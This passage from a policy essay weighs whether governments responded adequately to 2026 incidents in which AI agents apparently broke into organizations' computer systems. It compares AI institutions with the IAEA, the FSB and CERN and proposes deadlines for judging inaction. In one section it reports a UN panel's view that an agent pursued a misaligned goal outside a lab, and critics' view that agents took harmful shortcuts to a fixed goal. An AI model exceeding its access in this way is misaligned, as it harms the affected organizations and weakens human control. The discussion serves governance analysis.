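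It is hard to say how much of the response the incidents caused. In May, before the break-in became public, China had announced an AI dialogue with the United States, so the two governments would probably have talked in September anyway. The incident channel is the part of their agreement most likely to have been influenced by the summer's events. The Associated Press reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating. Chesterman had also noticed a change in mid-2026, when cybersecurity worries after the release of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, began to affect the American government's thinking.

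### Too small, too recent or too disputed?

The incidents were small compared with the disasters in the table. They affected computer systems at a few organizations, and no deaths have been reported. A finance minister in 2008 could see banks failing at home, whereas most governments knew about the AI break-ins only from the news.

But small accidents can still help governments prepare for larger ones. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 released little radiation and led to no new international body, but it prompted experts at the IAEA to draft guidelines on warning neighbouring countries and helping them after an accident. When Chernobyl exploded seven years later, governments turned those guidelines into two conventions in five months. The incidents of 2026 could be useful in the same way if governments now draft a definition of an AI incident and a reporting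 procedure, even if they do not adopt them until something worse happens.

The incidents were also recent. By early December, a little over four months had passed since OpenAI's admission. The nuclear conventions came five months after Chernobyl, and the Financial Stability Board came almost seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. These are among the fastest cases on record, and in both, governments were adding to an organization they already had. It would be unfair to expect a new AI agency by now, though four months is close to the fastest precedent for a simple duty to report incidents.

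The third doubt is about what the break-in showed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel said that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security.

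Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject that interpretation. They argue that the system worked as its developers built it, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. They think the panel treated a company's poor security as a technical mystery and gave too little attention to legal liability. They also object to attributing motives to agents, and suspect that other companies' disclosures of similar failures help advertise how powerful their models are.

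The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The panel also wrote that the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. And much of what researchers mean by misalignment is a system taking harmful shortcuts to reach an ordinary goal, whoever is to blame.

The disagreement still affects which institutions are needed. If the problem is a careless company, courts and national regulators can deal with it, and there is less need for an international agency. But if nobody knows how to keep capable agents under control, a careful company could have the same accident, and national liability would come too late for some victims. Tucker and colleagues have a strong case on who should pay, but a weaker one against international warnings, because a hospital or power company abroad needs to know about an intrusion long before a court decides who was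 negligent.

All three doubts have some merit, and the one about scale is probably the most important. Governments responded to a modest crisis with modest measures. This fits a version of the thesis in which bigger shocks produce bigger institutions, but it also fits the view that governments were never going to do more. Only a much larger disaster could show which is right.

### Is three years too short?

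The seven older bodies took a median of five years to found, counting the IAEA from the Baruch Plan. OpenAI's founders called for an international agency in May 2023, so governments had a little over three and a half years by December 2026. Only three of the seven older bodies were founded in less time.

All three built on earlier institutions or assessments. ICAO replaced an air navigation commission that dated from the Paris convention of 1919. The Financial Stability Board was an enlarged version of a forum that the G7 had set up in 1999. The IPCC followed almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments. *International AI Institutions* cites this last point, made by the researcher Huw Roberts, as a reason to doubt that AI was ready for a similar panel.

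France and Canada wanted an intergovernmental panel on AI in 2018, but they got a looser forum, the Global Partnership on AI. The idea returned in the proposals of 2023, and the members of the UN panel on AI took their seats in 2026. That looks quick only if the 2018 attempt is left out.

The time it took to found earlier organizations justifies patience only up to a point, because most of those in the table were under negotiation for much of that time. Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was founded three years and seven months later. Almost the same amount of time has passed since the OpenAI founders proposed an AI agency. The IAEA had a treaty, members and a headquarters city by that point, while the proposed AI agency has no draft treaty, and neither the United States nor China has asked for one.

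The comparison is a little unfair, because Eisenhower led one of the two nuclear superpowers and the OpenAI founders led a company. A fairer starting point might be September 2026, when a group of national leaders first asked UN members to explore creating an institution. That would make the process less than three months old. But anyone who starts the count there accepts that the obstacle for the previous three years was a lack of governments willing to begin, which waiting longer does not fix.

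Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement within a year of China's proposal, so drafting and signing a treaty need not take many years when the countries involved are willing. But WAICO requires very little of its members, so it is a poor guide to how long an inspectorate would take to create.

The argument that these bodies need more time is strongest for a joint frontier project, which has to build data centres and recruit a team after its members agree. CERN's first accelerator started running in 1957, eight years after the first proposal for the laboratory. The new European laboratory plans to open within months, but it is too small for frontier work.

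### How much money the UN lacks

The UN is short of money. Its members approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than the year before. At the end of 2025 they owed a record $1.57 billion in dues, roughly two-fifths of that year's budget. In January Guterres warned that the organization could run out of cash by July.

This limits what the UN can do itself. The $3 billion AI fund that Guterres wants would be almost as large as the UN's regular budget, so the fund has to rely on donors. Even taking part in meetings costs more than some governments can afford. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, ask for a trust fund like the IPCC's to help poorer participants attend. According to allAfrica, Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the dialogue's first meeting in July had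 never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

Poorer countries would also struggle to act on a warning. According to UN News, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have only six. An emergency desk would need to pay for training as well as communications equipment.

But an international agency does not have to depend on the UN's regular budget. The IAEA's members fund it separately, at a little over €400 million (roughly half a billion dollars) a year. An AI agency of that size would cost about one-seventh as much as the UN's regular budget, or about as much as Amazon planned to spend on data centres and other capital projects on an average day in 2026. The governments that could afford such an agency have not chosen to fund one.

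Money therefore explains well why the UN fund is missing and why the UN's AI office is small. It explains little about the lack of enforcement, which would have modest costs but involve a large loss of sovereignty. It also explains little about the lack of an incident desk, which would need only a few dozen staff and cost even less.

### Extending existing bodies

In their 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper on regime complexes, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expected some tasks to need entirely new institutions, but thought governments would more often have to adapt existing ones and extend their mandates. They noted that the declaration of the first AI safety summit, in 2023, also referred to cooperation through existing forums.

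Much of what happened later fits this expectation. The UN panel's secretariat draws on staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The Financial Stability Board has taken up AI as a threat to banks. According to Finlay, its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers in 2026 that a weakness in one widely used model could spread quickly. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want the UN to build a common safety baseline from the OECD's principles, the G7's code of conduct, the commitments companies made in Seoul, and existing engineering standards.

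Extending an existing body is also usually faster, as the three quickest cases in the table suggest, and it spares governments a fight over where to put the headquarters and who should run the organization. The drawback is that the body keeps its old members and habits. The IAEA, for example, knows how to inspect buildings but has no particular expertise in evaluating AI models.

Governments' preference for existing bodies can explain why they haven't founded new ones, but not why the work remains undone. An existing organization with the right mandate would fit a model just as well as a new one, yet governments have not asked one to inspect AI developers or receive mandatory warnings of AI emergencies. Governments also create new bodies when they want them, as the UN panel, WAICO and the European laboratory show.

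### When "too early" would stop being convincing

The claim that it is too early needs a deadline, because without one it could excuse any amount of inaction. The deadline should differ between the four models, since a duty to report incidents takes less time to set up than an inspectorate.

| Date | What governments could reasonably have done by then | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| May 2027, second Global Dialogue | Started work on a shared definition of an AI incident | Time is a weak explanation for the missing emergency body |
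| November 2027 | Agreed on the framework Guterres requested | Governments lack the will even for nonbinding measures |
| End of 2027 | Brought WAICO into force and given it a budget | WAICO's members wanted a forum more than a supplier of AI |
| End of 2028 | Opened formal talks on an agency with powers to verify | It was never mainly a matter of time |

The November 2027 date is the most useful, because Guterres named the period himself and the task is relatively easy. Gill describes the framework as neither a treaty nor a regulation, so no country would have to ratify it. Countries would use it to build their own safety systems. A delay of a few months would mean little, because a new secretary-general takes over in January 2027.

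The end of 2028 is five and a half years after the OpenAI founders' proposal, slightly longer than the median in the table. Even if no agency had opened by then, the historical record would still be a reason for patience if governments were negotiating a text, as it would have been for the International Criminal Court in the 1990s. Comparisons with the IAEA or CERN would no longer justify waiting if negotiations had not begun.

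A larger disaster would test the crisis thesis sooner. Suppose an AI agent shut down hospitals in several countries, people died, and investigators agreed on the cause. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments accepted a duty to notify other countries of nuclear accidents. If a year passed after the AI disaster without even a similar duty, the crisis thesis would be much harder to defend as a prediction about AI, and so would the view that governments only needed more time. If governments created an enforcement agency without such a disaster, that would show that a disaster was not necessary.
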